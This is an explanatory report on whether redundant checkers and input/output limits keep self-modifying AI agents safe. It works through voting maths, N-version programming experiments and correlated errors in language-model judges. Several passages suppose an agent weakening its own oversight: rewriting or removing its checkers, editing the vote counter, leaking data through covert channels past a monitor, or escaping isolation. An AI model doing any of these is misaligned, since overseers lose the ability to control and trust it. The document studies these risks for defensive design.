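# Redundancy and input/output limits as safety measures for AI systems that modify themselves

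## Self-modifying systems and the two safety measures

Redundancy and input/output limits are two general methods for making a machine safe. Redundancy means using several components for one job, so that the whole does not fail when one of them does. Airliners have more than one engine partly for this reason. An input/output limit restricts what information may reach a system, or what messages and actions may leave it. A payment terminal accepts a few types of message and ignores the rest. Engineers developed both methods for machines whose parts stay as the builder left them, and the usual arguments for their reliability depend on this.

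Some AI systems now alter their own parts while in use. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. It may also rewrite its own instructions, save lessons for later jobs, or edit the program that runs it. It is far from clear that duplicate checks and a list of permitted actions protect against such an agent as well as they would against one that doesn't change itself.

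### Degrees of self-modification

Self-modification is a lasting change a system makes to its own code, weights, memory or instructions that affects its later behaviour. (Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.) In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. A reminder to test that applies only to the current submission is a temporary adjustment. If the agent instead writes the rule into its standing instructions, the rule applies to every later job, and the agent has modified itself. The version after such a change is the successor of the version before it.

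A system can modify itself without improving. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adopts a three-level scheme that Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. The lowest level is plain self-modification, and the paper's example is a computer virus that alters its own code. Systems at the second level get better at tasks within a fixed framework, and systems at the third get better at improving themselves. Even the lowest level can make a safety check unreliable, because an edit that makes an agent no more capable can still disable a checker.

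In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguished three degrees of self-modification. A system with no self-modification and no memory starts afresh at every input, like a program that maps a photograph to a label. A partially self-modifying system uses a fixed general algorithm to change its data or knowledge, such as learned weights or rules. A totally self-modifying system can change any part of its code. They thought few systems in operation could do this, because such systems become very unstable, but cited some forms of evolutionary computation in which the rules of evolution can also evolve.

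That estimate is now out of date. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, by 6 August 2026, had been rewriting its own tools, prompts and core program for 161 days while talking to the public. Its self-modification is not quite total, because it cannot ordinarily change a launcher and certain rule files.

The boundary of the lowest degree, "no memory", is also not always clear. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the environment can store information even when the system cannot. A program with no memory of its own can still write a file and read it the next day, so whether an agent with disk access counts as "no memory" or "partial self-modification" depends on what is considered part of the agent.

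Developers can also allow different degrees of modification at different stages of a system's life. They commonly allow a lot of change in training and then restrict it for validation and deployment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues saw a danger in late modifications, made after validation and just before release, which could void all the validation effort. An agent that modifies itself in deployment routinely makes late modifications. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues still did not recommend banning learning outside the laboratory, because a ban would rule out many useful applications, such as personal assistants.

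### Which parts change

Zhang and colleagues sort current systems by the layer that changes: instructions, memory and skills, weights, or the surrounding code. Other surveys use different categories, such as model, context, tools and architecture in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), but the choice matters little.

GEPA, a 2025 method that rewrites an agent's prompts after reflecting on records of its runs, works in the instruction layer. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, class it as an external loop, so it counts as self-modification only if the loop and the agent are treated as one system. ReasoningBank works in the memory layer, saving experience from earlier tasks for reuse in later ones. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give an example for the weight layer: self-adapting language models, which produce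 training material or edits to update their own parameters. They also cite *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), a system that revises its orchestration code, the ordinary program that feeds the model its input and executes its actions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of rewritten agents, also works in the orchestration code layer.

A system can change its instructions, memory or weights while the algorithm that makes the changes stays fixed, which is partial self-modification. If the system changes its code, it may change that algorithm too.

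Knowing the layer does not settle how far the effects of a change reach. Pu and colleagues therefore sort components by function. They write $h$ for the policy that carries out tasks, $B$ for the choices that govern how the policy learns, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the procedure that revises those choices. In each cycle the system draws on new experience $E$ and on feedback $F$. If a prime marks the version that comes out of the cycle, the process is:

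$$h' = \mathcal{A}_B(h, E)$$

$$(B', \mathcal{U}') = \mathcal{U}(B, h', F)$$

In the first line, $\mathcal{A}_B$ is the learning process under the current choices. In the other line, $\mathcal{U}$ appears on both sides because the current procedure for making changes may produce its own replacement. For the coding agent, an instruction to run tests before submitting belongs to $h$, a rule about which corrected runs to train on belongs to $B$, and the procedure that produces such rules is $\mathcal{U}$. All three could be a few lines of text in a prompt, so a reviewer who knows only that "the agent edited a prompt" can't tell which of them changed.

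Gong and colleagues explain that if an agent keeps an unsafe repair as a reusable skill, this harms later tasks. If the agent changes its procedure for admitting skills so that it skips security checks, this may harm many later updates. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that the same content may be benign as passing context, unsafe as a permanent memory, and critical once it becomes a workflow rule.

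### Redundancy, input/output limits and write access

Redundancy is a common way to make information systems robust, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call for spare capacity wherever people rely on an AI system to prevent harm. Common-mode failure, in which several redundant components fail on the same input or from the same cause, limits the value of redundancy. For example, a single flood can disable two backup generators in the same basement.

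Input/output limits range from complete isolation to light filtering. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues begin with four classes of system, those with inputs, outputs, both or neither, but most AI systems have both. For an agent that is supposed to do work, the practical limit is a rule about which inputs and outputs to allow.

Write access is the set of components that a system can change. With file permissions, for example, an employee may be able to read the payroll but not edit it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with narrow write access. The agent's scoring programs and credentials sit in a protected kernel, the part of an architecture that lies outside the system's write access and enforces rules on the rest. The kernel rejects any self-modification that changes even one byte of its files. The agent also cannot read those files, but this is a separate restriction because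 write access covers only what a system can change.

### An agent with three checkers and a filter

An agent that does software work for a small company might read files, edit code, run tests and send messages. In this example, three separate programs, called checkers, examine each action before it takes effect. Each checker reads the proposed action and the record of what led up to it, then votes "safe" or "unsafe". If the majority votes "safe", the action goes to a filter, which blocks any action that is not on a list. The three checkers provide the redundancy, and the filter is the output limit. All four are monitors, which are components that observe a system's inputs, outputs or state and can block or change an action.

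Before deployment, the company tested the checkers on a large collection of unsafe actions from trials of the original agent. Each checker voted "safe" on 1% of them. The agent can modify itself, and it matters a lot whether it has write access to the checkers, the filter and the list. The example allows for either case.

Real deployments already look somewhat like this. In Ouroboros, a panel of several models reviews the agent's edits to itself, and a review that lacks the required quorum cannot count as a clean pass. In public conversation, the agent may use only the tools on a strict list. Unlike the three checkers in the example, which judge single actions, the panel judges changes to the program. This makes it a modification gate, a check that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification before it takes effect.

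Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing and a recent block rate of 63.5%, so the panel does not approve edits automatically. But the block rate does not measure how many harmful edits got through, which is the figure that corresponds to the 1% in the example. The record also covers only one agent and comes from that agent's own developers. They acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent, which would be a common-mode failure.

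### Three questions about a check

"Do the checks stay reliable once the agent can modify itself?" runs together three questions with different answers.

One question is whether the check still exists after the agent modifies itself. If the three checkers are files that the agent can edit, a successor may run with two of them, or none. Even without malice, an agent trying to save money might remove a slow component whose purpose is undocumented. Whether it can do so depends on its write access, which the owner can often set. One mode of Ouroboros blocks all edits to its own program, another permits ordinary edits but protects the files that govern it, and a third permits edits even to those files, subject to review.

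A check can remain intact and still lose the information it needs. If the agent writes itself a tool that bundles twenty steps into a single command, for example, the checkers receive one line instead of twenty. Ouroboros is a real but milder case. Its review panel runs in every mode, but in the mode that saves context no reviewer examines the whole program, so an edit that is dangerous only through its effect on distant code may look harmless. The problem grows if the agent can alter its own channels. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned that channels and behaviour then change in response to each other, and that the system may become unpredictable. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with fixed weights, after repeated feedback on their tasks, leaked confidential information through covert channels although a monitor was reading their messages.

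The assumptions behind the check's guarantee may no longer hold after the agent modifies itself. The 1% miss rate in the example applies only to three checkers and a particular collection of the original agent's actions. A successor with new skills may go wrong in ways that the collection does not contain, and then nobody knows the miss rate. Gong and colleagues raise the same worry about modification gates, where safety tests designed for one update procedure may no longer cover the candidates that its successor generates. The vote also depends on the checkers seldom failing together, and the filter depends on the listed actions staying harmless whatever the agent has learned to do with them.

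The questions should be kept apart because the most natural remedy, putting the checks beyond the agent's write access, settles only whether the checks exist. In *Infinity Machine*, for example, the kernel kept the scoring programs out of the agent's reach, but the developers still name the surrounding harness as the main remaining risk, because the hidden test sets were only as good as the verifiers the operator had written. Two of those verifiers stayed exploitable for a full iteration before the developers fixed them.

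### What "poorly understood" means

Engineers know a good deal about using both measures with fixed systems, but even there the intuitions have gaps. In their 2019 survey, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues discuss restrictions on the timing of exchanges. For instance, a system may receive input only at regular intervals, or only once the other side has finished its message, but send output at any moment. They write that such restrictions may appear safer, but that this intuition "requires deeper analysis". Their remark concerns restricted input and output in general. Self-modification, which they treat elsewhere in the survey, adds to the difficulty.

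By the autumn of 2026, researchers had described the gap more exactly. Pu and colleagues ask under what conditions requirements that each update meets on its own will still hold once the updates combine and the updating procedure itself changes, and they list this as an open problem. In the running example, one edit might add a harmless tool to the filter's list, and a later edit might give that tool a new function. A reviewer could reasonably approve each edit alone. Gong and colleagues frame the problem using invariants, which are properties that are true at the start and stay true after every permitted step. They ask, but do not answer, which safety properties can be invariants across long and mixed sequences of updates.

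Evidence is also thin because few researchers have looked for it. Chen and colleagues classified 683 papers on the safety of agents that update themselves, and found that the work concentrates on what gets into an agent's memory and on stopping bad actions as they occur. Few studies repair a fault, let the agent keep changing, and then test whether the fault returns in later versions. Pu and colleagues find that experimenters who follow a system through revisions of its own improvement procedure focus mostly on gains in capability, and much less on whether the constraints held.

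## Redundant checking, and what happens when one process rewrites the checkers

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine can give dependable answers when each of its parts sometimes misfires. His basic method was to feed the same information into several identical machines and accept the majority result. The company in the running example does much the same when it puts three checkers in front of its agent and counts their votes. Von Neumann's formula gives the company's gain in the best case, and that gain depends on the conditions he set out.

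### The two-out-of-three vote

Suppose that each checker misses an unsafe action with probability $p$, and that a miss by one checker makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two checkers miss or when all three do. There are three possible pairs, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$, and all three miss with probability $p^3$. The vote therefore misses with probability

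$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.01$ this comes to 0.000298, so three checkers that each miss 1% of unsafe actions would together miss about 0.03%. Five such checkers would miss about 0.001%. But at $p = 0.5$ the vote is no better than one checker, and above that it is worse.

For this formula, von Neumann required that the errors be independent and that all three lines carry the same signal when nothing has gone wrong. The checkers meet the second condition if they all answer the same question about the same action. Without independence, von Neumann could only bound the error by adding the separate probabilities, which gives 3% here. That bound is loose, but a vote can do worse than a single checker. If misses always came in pairs, and each of the three pairs missed together on 0.5% of unsafe actions, each checker would miss 1% and the vote would miss 1.5%.

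The component that counts the votes can fail as well. If it reverses the result with probability $\varepsilon$, the whole arrangement misses with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2-2p^3).$$

A counter that errs once in a thousand votes raises the miss rate from 0.03% to 0.13%. A counter that errs as often as the checkers do, at 1%, raises it to 1.03%, which is worse than using one checker and no vote. As von Neumann observed, an output cannot be more reliable than the last component that produces it. He avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires and reading the signal from the whole bundle, so that no single component determined the output. The software agent can't avoid it this way, because at some point one piece of code either runs the action or doesn't.

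### Shared causes and hard inputs

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three checkers, perhaps because they all read a log that sometimes omits the name of the file an action will delete. All three then miss together on 0.1% of unsafe actions. Each also misses another 0.9% for reasons of its own, which voting reduces to 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent checkers.

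The shared cause accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining misses, and adding checkers does not reduce those. With five checkers, the miss rate would be just over 0.10%. The company would prevent more misses by fixing the log than by buying two more checkers.

Checkers tend to fail together even when they have no part in common. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985, with a model that Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, apply to programs written by language models. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program fails on input $x$, given that some particular development process produced it. This number is the difficulty of the input. If two teams use the same process and never talk to each other, both of their programs fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

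$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $E$ stands for the average over inputs and $\mathrm{Var}$ for the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

The variance can easily be the larger term. Suppose that 5% of unsafe actions are hard, and that each checker misses a hard one with probability 0.2 and never misses the rest. The average miss rate is again 1%. But two checkers both miss 0.2% of unsafe actions, twenty times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. A majority vote of three checkers misses 0.52%, so it removes only about half of a single checker's misses.

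Stricter separation between the teams would not help, because the model already assumes perfect separation when it squares $\theta(x)$. The variance depends on the inputs and on the process that all the teams follow. Two people who have never met will still both stumble over the same confusing clause in a tax form. Reducing shared failures requires either making the hard inputs easier or using processes that tend to fail on different inputs.

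In 1989, Littlewood and Miller worked out the case where the two programs come from different processes, with difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The variance is then replaced by the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. This covariance can be negative, so a pair of programs may do better than independence predicts if the inputs one fails on are easy for the other. According to Almeida and colleagues, independence is only one possibility under these models, and probably an unlikely one.

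### Twenty-seven students and forty-eight programs by coding agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In multi-version programming, or N-version programming, several teams write the same program and the output is chosen by a vote among the versions. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

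Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The paper's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The failures also did not come from a habit taught on one campus, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Several students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this shared mistake made more than one program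 fail on the same input only eight times. Sharing a fault is therefore different from failing together, and the failures are what matter for voting.

Knight and Leveson had refuted independence for only one problem, and they expressly did not claim that voting was useless. Almeida and colleagues point out that a later experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) found far fewer coincident failures. That experiment had better-trained programmers, stable specifications and a cleaner development protocol. Its result fits the Eckhardt–Lee model quite well, since a clearer specification should make the hard inputs easier.

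Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They kept the specification, the 200-test entrance examination and the million random inputs. They combined five agent programs, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one version. Forty-eight versions passed the entrance tests. At least two of these versions failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the versions failed independently.

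The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures is lower than in 1986, partly because one poor version inflates the expected number. That version failed on 10,469 inputs, and by simple arithmetic its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Among versions in a single language, the observed number was 17 to 155 times the expected number. Using different tools and languages also gave less variety than one might expect. Of the 158 pairs of versions from different agent programs where both versions failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

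Most of these failures came from the same geometry error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, although the smallest circle containing them can be smaller. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This part seems hard rather than ambiguous, because whether the points fit has a definite answer.

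Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and computed the majority result for each. On average, single versions failed 387.44 times per million inputs, and groups of three failed 130.99 times. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single version failed 10,469 times.

More than half of the improvement in the mean, however, comes from outvoting the one poor program, without which the average for single versions would be about 173 failures. The remaining failures were concentrated in some of the groups, as 11,844 groups never failed and the others failed about 415 times each on average. For comparison, three independent programs that each failed 419 times in a million would give a wrong majority about once in two million inputs. Voting in this experiment was effective at removing isolated failures but removed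 almost none of the failures that programs shared.

### How much diversity buys

A single specification that has been public since the 1980s is a narrow base for conclusions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a broader one, with twelve models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how much of the improvement expected if programs failed independently was achieved by majority voting. Votes among three programs achieved 0.43 of that improvement, and votes among five achieved 0.44. The share of fully correct results rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five.

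The choice of model mattered most. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the fraction fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. If checkers behave like these programs, a company that builds its three checkers from one model with three different prompts should expect little benefit from the vote. Nogueira and colleagues also found that the programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a problem for safety because unusual cases are often the ones people worry about.

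They then read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the patterns came from the same mistaken idea. Test results can make checkers look more diverse than they are, and a later input may trigger the mistake they share. The study did not include the largest models, and its problems came from programming contests. The mixed votes also did not beat the best single model. The strongest pairing reached a reliability of 0.97, while its better member scored 0.98 alone.

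Almeida and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a different rule. They count a pair as failing only if both programs fail, which for checkers corresponds to blocking an action whenever either checker rejects it. They compared programs by 14 models with programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before language models were common, for three simple mathematical tasks. Generated programs shared failures with each other, as human programs did. Pairing a human program with a generated one usually gave the largest gain. In a task about factorials, with an average failure rate of one in 100,000, these mixed pairs failed 407 times less often than single programs. The factor was 212 for purely human pairs and 119 for purely generated pairs.

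At that failure rate, independent failures would have given a factor of 100,000, and even the best of these pairs fell far short of that. In another task, some mixed pairs did better than independence, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for. The very large factors in the study are hard to interpret. One combination of human programs with weaker models scored nearly three million, which Almeida and colleagues call deceptive because almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. Randomness in generation made the generated programs differ more from each other in two of the tasks but did not improve their pairings with human programs in any, so the useful difference seems to come from a program's origin.

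Letting any one checker block an action reduces misses, but every false alarm then stops the agent. Majority voting is a compromise between the two kinds of error. Studies that count only failures to compute the right output don't show how often false alarms from safety checks would stop the agent under the stricter rule.

Testing cannot easily settle whether a set of checkers is independent enough. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The company's target is more modest, but to show with 95% confidence that the vote misses fewer than 0.03% of unsafe actions, it would need to test about 10,000 representative unsafe actions without a single wrong majority. That is possible if the checkers stay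 the same for years, but much less practical if the agent produces a new successor every day and the checkers change with it.

### Language models that judge

The programs in these experiments compute answers, whereas many checkers in current agents are language models that judge proposed actions. These checkers may also make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different providers.

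In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

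Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways when generating code. Both findings may well be right, because one study measured which wrong answers models chose and the other measured which inputs broke their programs. It is hard to say which finding better predicts how safety checkers behave. A judgement of "safe" or "unsafe" looks more like a multiple-choice answer than a program, which is a reason to take the more worrying finding, the one about wrong answers, seriously.

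A judge's similarity to the agent matters, as well as its similarity to the other judges. If the agent does something harmful because its model fails to detect the harm, a judge built on the same model will probably miss it too. The agent's mistakes also come disproportionately from the kinds of case its model handles badly, so they are not a random sample of the test collection behind the 1% figure.

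### When the agent rewrites its checkers

In all of these studies, the versions stayed fixed once written. Now suppose that the company's agent has write access to its three checkers and to the code that counts their votes. Most claims about this case are inferences, because none of the experiments above let an agent rewrite the checkers that judge it. The percentages below follow from the voting formula and stated assumptions.

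In the simplest case, the agent tidies up by replacing three programs that do the same job with three copies of a single improved program. The system still counts three votes for every action, but they are always identical, so the miss rate is that of one program. If the new program is as good as each old one, the miss rate rises from 0.03% back to 1%. Installing only two copies would have the same effect, because their identical votes always form a majority and the third checker can't change the result.

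An agent might instead write three different programs. Their combined miss rate would then be between 0.03% and 1%, and the evidence from generated code suggests the upper part of that range. If a vote among the agent's checkers captured 27% of the possible gain, as Nogueira and colleagues found for votes within one model, it would miss about 0.74% of unsafe actions. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from one kind of program to another, but it suggests that three different programs may add little protection when one model wrote them all. The same holds when one model writes several of the gates that judge a modification.

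When one agent rewrites all the checkers, it introduces a common cause of failure that the system did not have before. The original checkers may have come from three suppliers with different training, tools and habits. After the rewrite, any misconception the agent has about what is dangerous goes into all three. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, one process now produces all three versions, and it also produces the actions they check.

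Pressure to save time could do similar damage without any rewriting. Suppose an update procedure removes any component whose removal doesn't lower measured performance, and one action in a thousand is unsafe. The third checker decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which happens on about 2% of unsafe actions if they fail independently. It therefore prevents a miss about once in 50,000 actions. In a trial of several thousand actions, the system would very likely run faster without the third checker and appear just as safe.

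The effect of removing a checker depends on how the vote counter treats a tie, which a busy reviewer could overlook. If the counter still requires two "safe" votes, a problem gets through only when both remaining checkers miss it, so the miss rate falls to 0.01% but false alarms increase. If a tie counts as "safe", one miss is enough and the rate rises to 1.99%, about twice that of a single checker. A procedure that selects for speed and few interruptions would favour the second rule.

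An optimiser that selects for accuracy would also drop the vote. In the experiments of Nogueira and colleagues, using three programs raised reliability by only 0.02 over the average single program, and no mixture beat the strongest model. Given those results, the optimiser would keep only the strongest model, which would be the right choice on the measured problems. But the company would lose protection against failures that its test collection does not contain, and the optimiser cannot account for those unless someone finds a way to score them.

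An edit to the vote counter can undo the benefit of all three checkers at once. Suppose the agent changes the counter so that one "safe" vote is enough, perhaps because the old rule held up too much work. Each checker still misses 1% in individual tests, but the arrangement as a whole now misses 2.97%. Von Neumann's formula treats the counter's errors as random with a fixed probability, and under that assumption a well-built counter adds very little risk. An edit breaks the assumption because it changes the rule for every later vote. Putting the counter outside the agent's write access therefore adds more safety than protecting any one checker.

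Suppose that the agent replaces its three checkers one at a time with a new version that, through an unnoticed fault, misses half of all unsafe actions. After the first replacement, the vote misses about 1% of unsafe actions, up from 0.03%. The rate stays this low because the two good checkers usually outvote the faulty one. After the second replacement, the two faulty copies outvote the remaining good checker whenever they disagree with it, and the miss rate rises to 50%. Replacing the third checker leaves the rate at 50%.

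So the interval between updates matters as much as their quality. Suppose that the agent takes a thousand actions a day, one of them unsafe. The faulty checker disagrees with the other two about once every two days, which gives someone a chance to notice the fault. If the faulty version replaces the other two within an hour, it will probably do so before any disagreement occurs. Once all three checkers run the same code, they never disagree, so the log shows fewer problems than it did when the system worked.

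Von Neumann described a related effect in networks that feed their output back into their input. A simple memory circuit that makes one mistake keeps it until another mistake happens to reverse it. He warned that a machine may in this way retain and perpetuate its errors, and that the statistics of his construction then no longer hold. His remedy was to keep shuffling the wires so that the same signals did not return to the same components. An agent that writes its successor's checkers is a much more complicated feedback loop. The comparison is only an analogy, but it highlights the formula's assumption that errors arise afresh at each step, which fails when checkers inherit earlier errors.

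### Renewal, old versions and a second compiler

Some established techniques do keep redundancy useful while the parts change. Each relies on something that the changing parts cannot alter.

Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov developed one of them for replicas, which are copies of a service that run on separate computers. Their *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) allows a faulty replica to behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. To tolerate $f$ faulty replicas, the service needs at least $3f+1$ replicas, or four to tolerate one. Without repairs, this limit counts every replica that fails over the life of the system. A four-replica service that runs for years will eventually have two faulty replicas, especially if an attacker can take them over one at a time.

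Castro and Liskov therefore renew the replicas in turn, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. A timer interrupts a replica and restarts it from a trusted copy of its code. The replica then compares its stored data with that of the others and replaces whatever is corrupt. The system staggers the renewals so that enough replicas stay in service. It can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one time window. The length of the window depends on how often replicas are renewed, and can be as short as a few minutes under normal conditions.

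The guarantee holds only if each replica has a timer that its own software cannot stop, read-only memory for the recovery code and secure hardware for its secret key. The faults must also be sufficiently independent, since a flaw common to all the replicas would make more than a third of them fail at once. Renewal would deal well with slow corruption in the company's checkers. It would also stop a faulty version from accumulating copies, as long as the trusted code is the good version.

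But a self-modifying system has no obvious trusted copy. Restoring the original checkers during renewal discards every improvement, while installing the agent's latest version quickly spreads any fault it contains. Somebody has to decide when a new version may become the reference and ensure that it reaches no more than the tolerable number of replicas within one window. Castro and Liskov's protocol doesn't cover that decision, because it assumes that correct code is available.

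The company could also keep its old checkers and give them a veto, so that an action would run only if both the old and new panels passed it. Even if the new checkers were badly rewritten and brought no improvement, the two panels together cannot miss more unsafe actions than the old panel alone would miss on the same actions. This holds however correlated the panels are.

For this to work, the agent must not be able to modify the old version or the rule that combines the verdicts. The old version must also still be able to assess the agent's actions. A checker with no information about a tool the agent has just written may object to every use of it, or approve every use. The guarantee compares the two panels only on the same actions, so it does not ensure that the old panel's miss rate will hold when the actions change. False alarms would probably increase with each successor, and so would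 the temptation to retire the old checkers.

The results of Almeida and colleagues give some support to keeping earlier versions of the checkers anyway. Their best pairs combined programs of different origin. By analogy, a checker that people wrote before the agent began to change may be more useful than another checker by the agent, even if the human-written one is less accurate by itself. However, we can't estimate the size of that benefit from contest programs, and it would be smaller for a retained version written by an earlier successor of the same agent.

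The third technique concerns a program that produces its own next version. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a file that a computer can run, and compilers often compile themselves. Ken Thompson pointed out in a 1984 lecture that a tampered compiler can pass the tampering on to its successor even when the source code is clean. Reading the source therefore does not reveal the problem, and rebuilding the compiler with itself reproduces it.

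In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler uses a second compiler to check a suspect one. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code, and $T$ an unrelated compiler. First, $T$ compiles $s$ to produce $X$. The files $X$ and $A$ will differ because $T$ translates code differently, but $X$ should behave as $s$ prescribes. Then $X$ compiles $s$ to produce $Y$. If $A$ was faithfully compiled from $s$, $Y$ should be identical to $A$, bit for bit. A difference means that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which program is at fault. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, one of which was deliberately corrupted.

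The method depends much less on diversity than a vote does. If $T$ has an ordinary bug that affects the result, the files will normally differ and the investigator gets a false alarm. A tampered compiler passes only if $T$ or the surrounding tools contain matching tampering. The investigator doesn't need to know any failure rates, and $T$ doesn't need to be good enough for everyday use. The method does require the exact source code, a translation that gives the same file every time, and a trustworthy computer to run the comparison on.

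An agent that changes its own program could undergo a similar test. An independent build system would build the successor from the source code the reviewers had approved and compare the result with the agent's proposed successor. This would catch a successor that differs from its approved source, but the reviewers would still have to find any harmful instructions in the source itself.

The test is harder to apply to a change of weights. Training twice on the same data often does not produce exactly the same weights, so a successor might not match its reconstruction even if it was trained as stated. A perfect match would show only that the stated data and procedure had produced the weights. Reviewers could not work out the resulting behaviour from the data the way a patient programmer can work out a compiler's behaviour from its source code.

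## Limits on inputs and outputs around a fixed system

Suppose first that the agent does not modify itself. The company's three checkers judge whether an action is dangerous and are sometimes wrong, while its filter only looks the action up on a list of allowed actions. If deleting a backup is not on the list, the filter blocks every request to delete one, and nobody has to estimate a miss rate. Such limits can therefore give guarantees that hold every time, as long as they cover everything they need to.

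### Systems with and without inputs and outputs

In the four-class scheme of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, a system with neither inputs nor outputs should be unable to learn about the world or affect it. They still see a remote risk that a program evolving inside an isolated simulation could break out or suffer. A system with outputs but no inputs, such as a generator of prime numbers, cannot learn about the people around it. But its results may be wrong, and an automated philosopher in this class could produce arguments that persuade a reader to commit suicide.

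A system with inputs but no outputs should be unable to act on what it learns. In the survey's example of what could still go wrong, a system watches television, discovers that its surroundings are artificial and looks for a way out. The fourth class allows both inputs and outputs, so it provides no protection.

Keeping a system in a class without outputs is hard because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues count observation from outside as an output. A researcher who looks at the isolated simulation therefore moves it into another class. Practical proposals tend to narrow the channels instead of removing them. In 2012, Yampolskiy extended the scheme to nine classes by allowing for censored inputs and outputs.

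### Sources, messages and actions

A developer can restrict what the system can learn from. If the company never gives its agent the payroll, the agent cannot copy it into a message. This protects well against disclosure because no filter has to recognise salary figures on their way out. It protects less well against inference, since an agent that reads the bank statements may work out most of the salaries. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, for example when it is asked to fix a bug in the payroll program.

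Another limit is on the number of possible messages. An answer of $k$ bits can take $2^k$ forms, so a yes-or-no answer has two and a three-bit answer has eight. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal by Yampolskiy to restrict a superintelligence (a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human) to yes-or-no answers, to make it harder for it to manipulate the people who question it.

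Limiting the system to a few possible messages helps because people can examine all of them in advance. The company could write down eight possible answers and decide what it would do after each. But twenty yes-or-no answers form 1,048,576 possible sequences, too many to examine one by one. Timing can also carry information. If the reader can tell in which minute of an hour an answer arrives, a "yes" or "no" has 120 distinguishable forms, so it can carry almost seven bits instead of one. Even a single yes-or-no answer can do a lot of damage if it is wrong about something like whether a bridge is safe to open.

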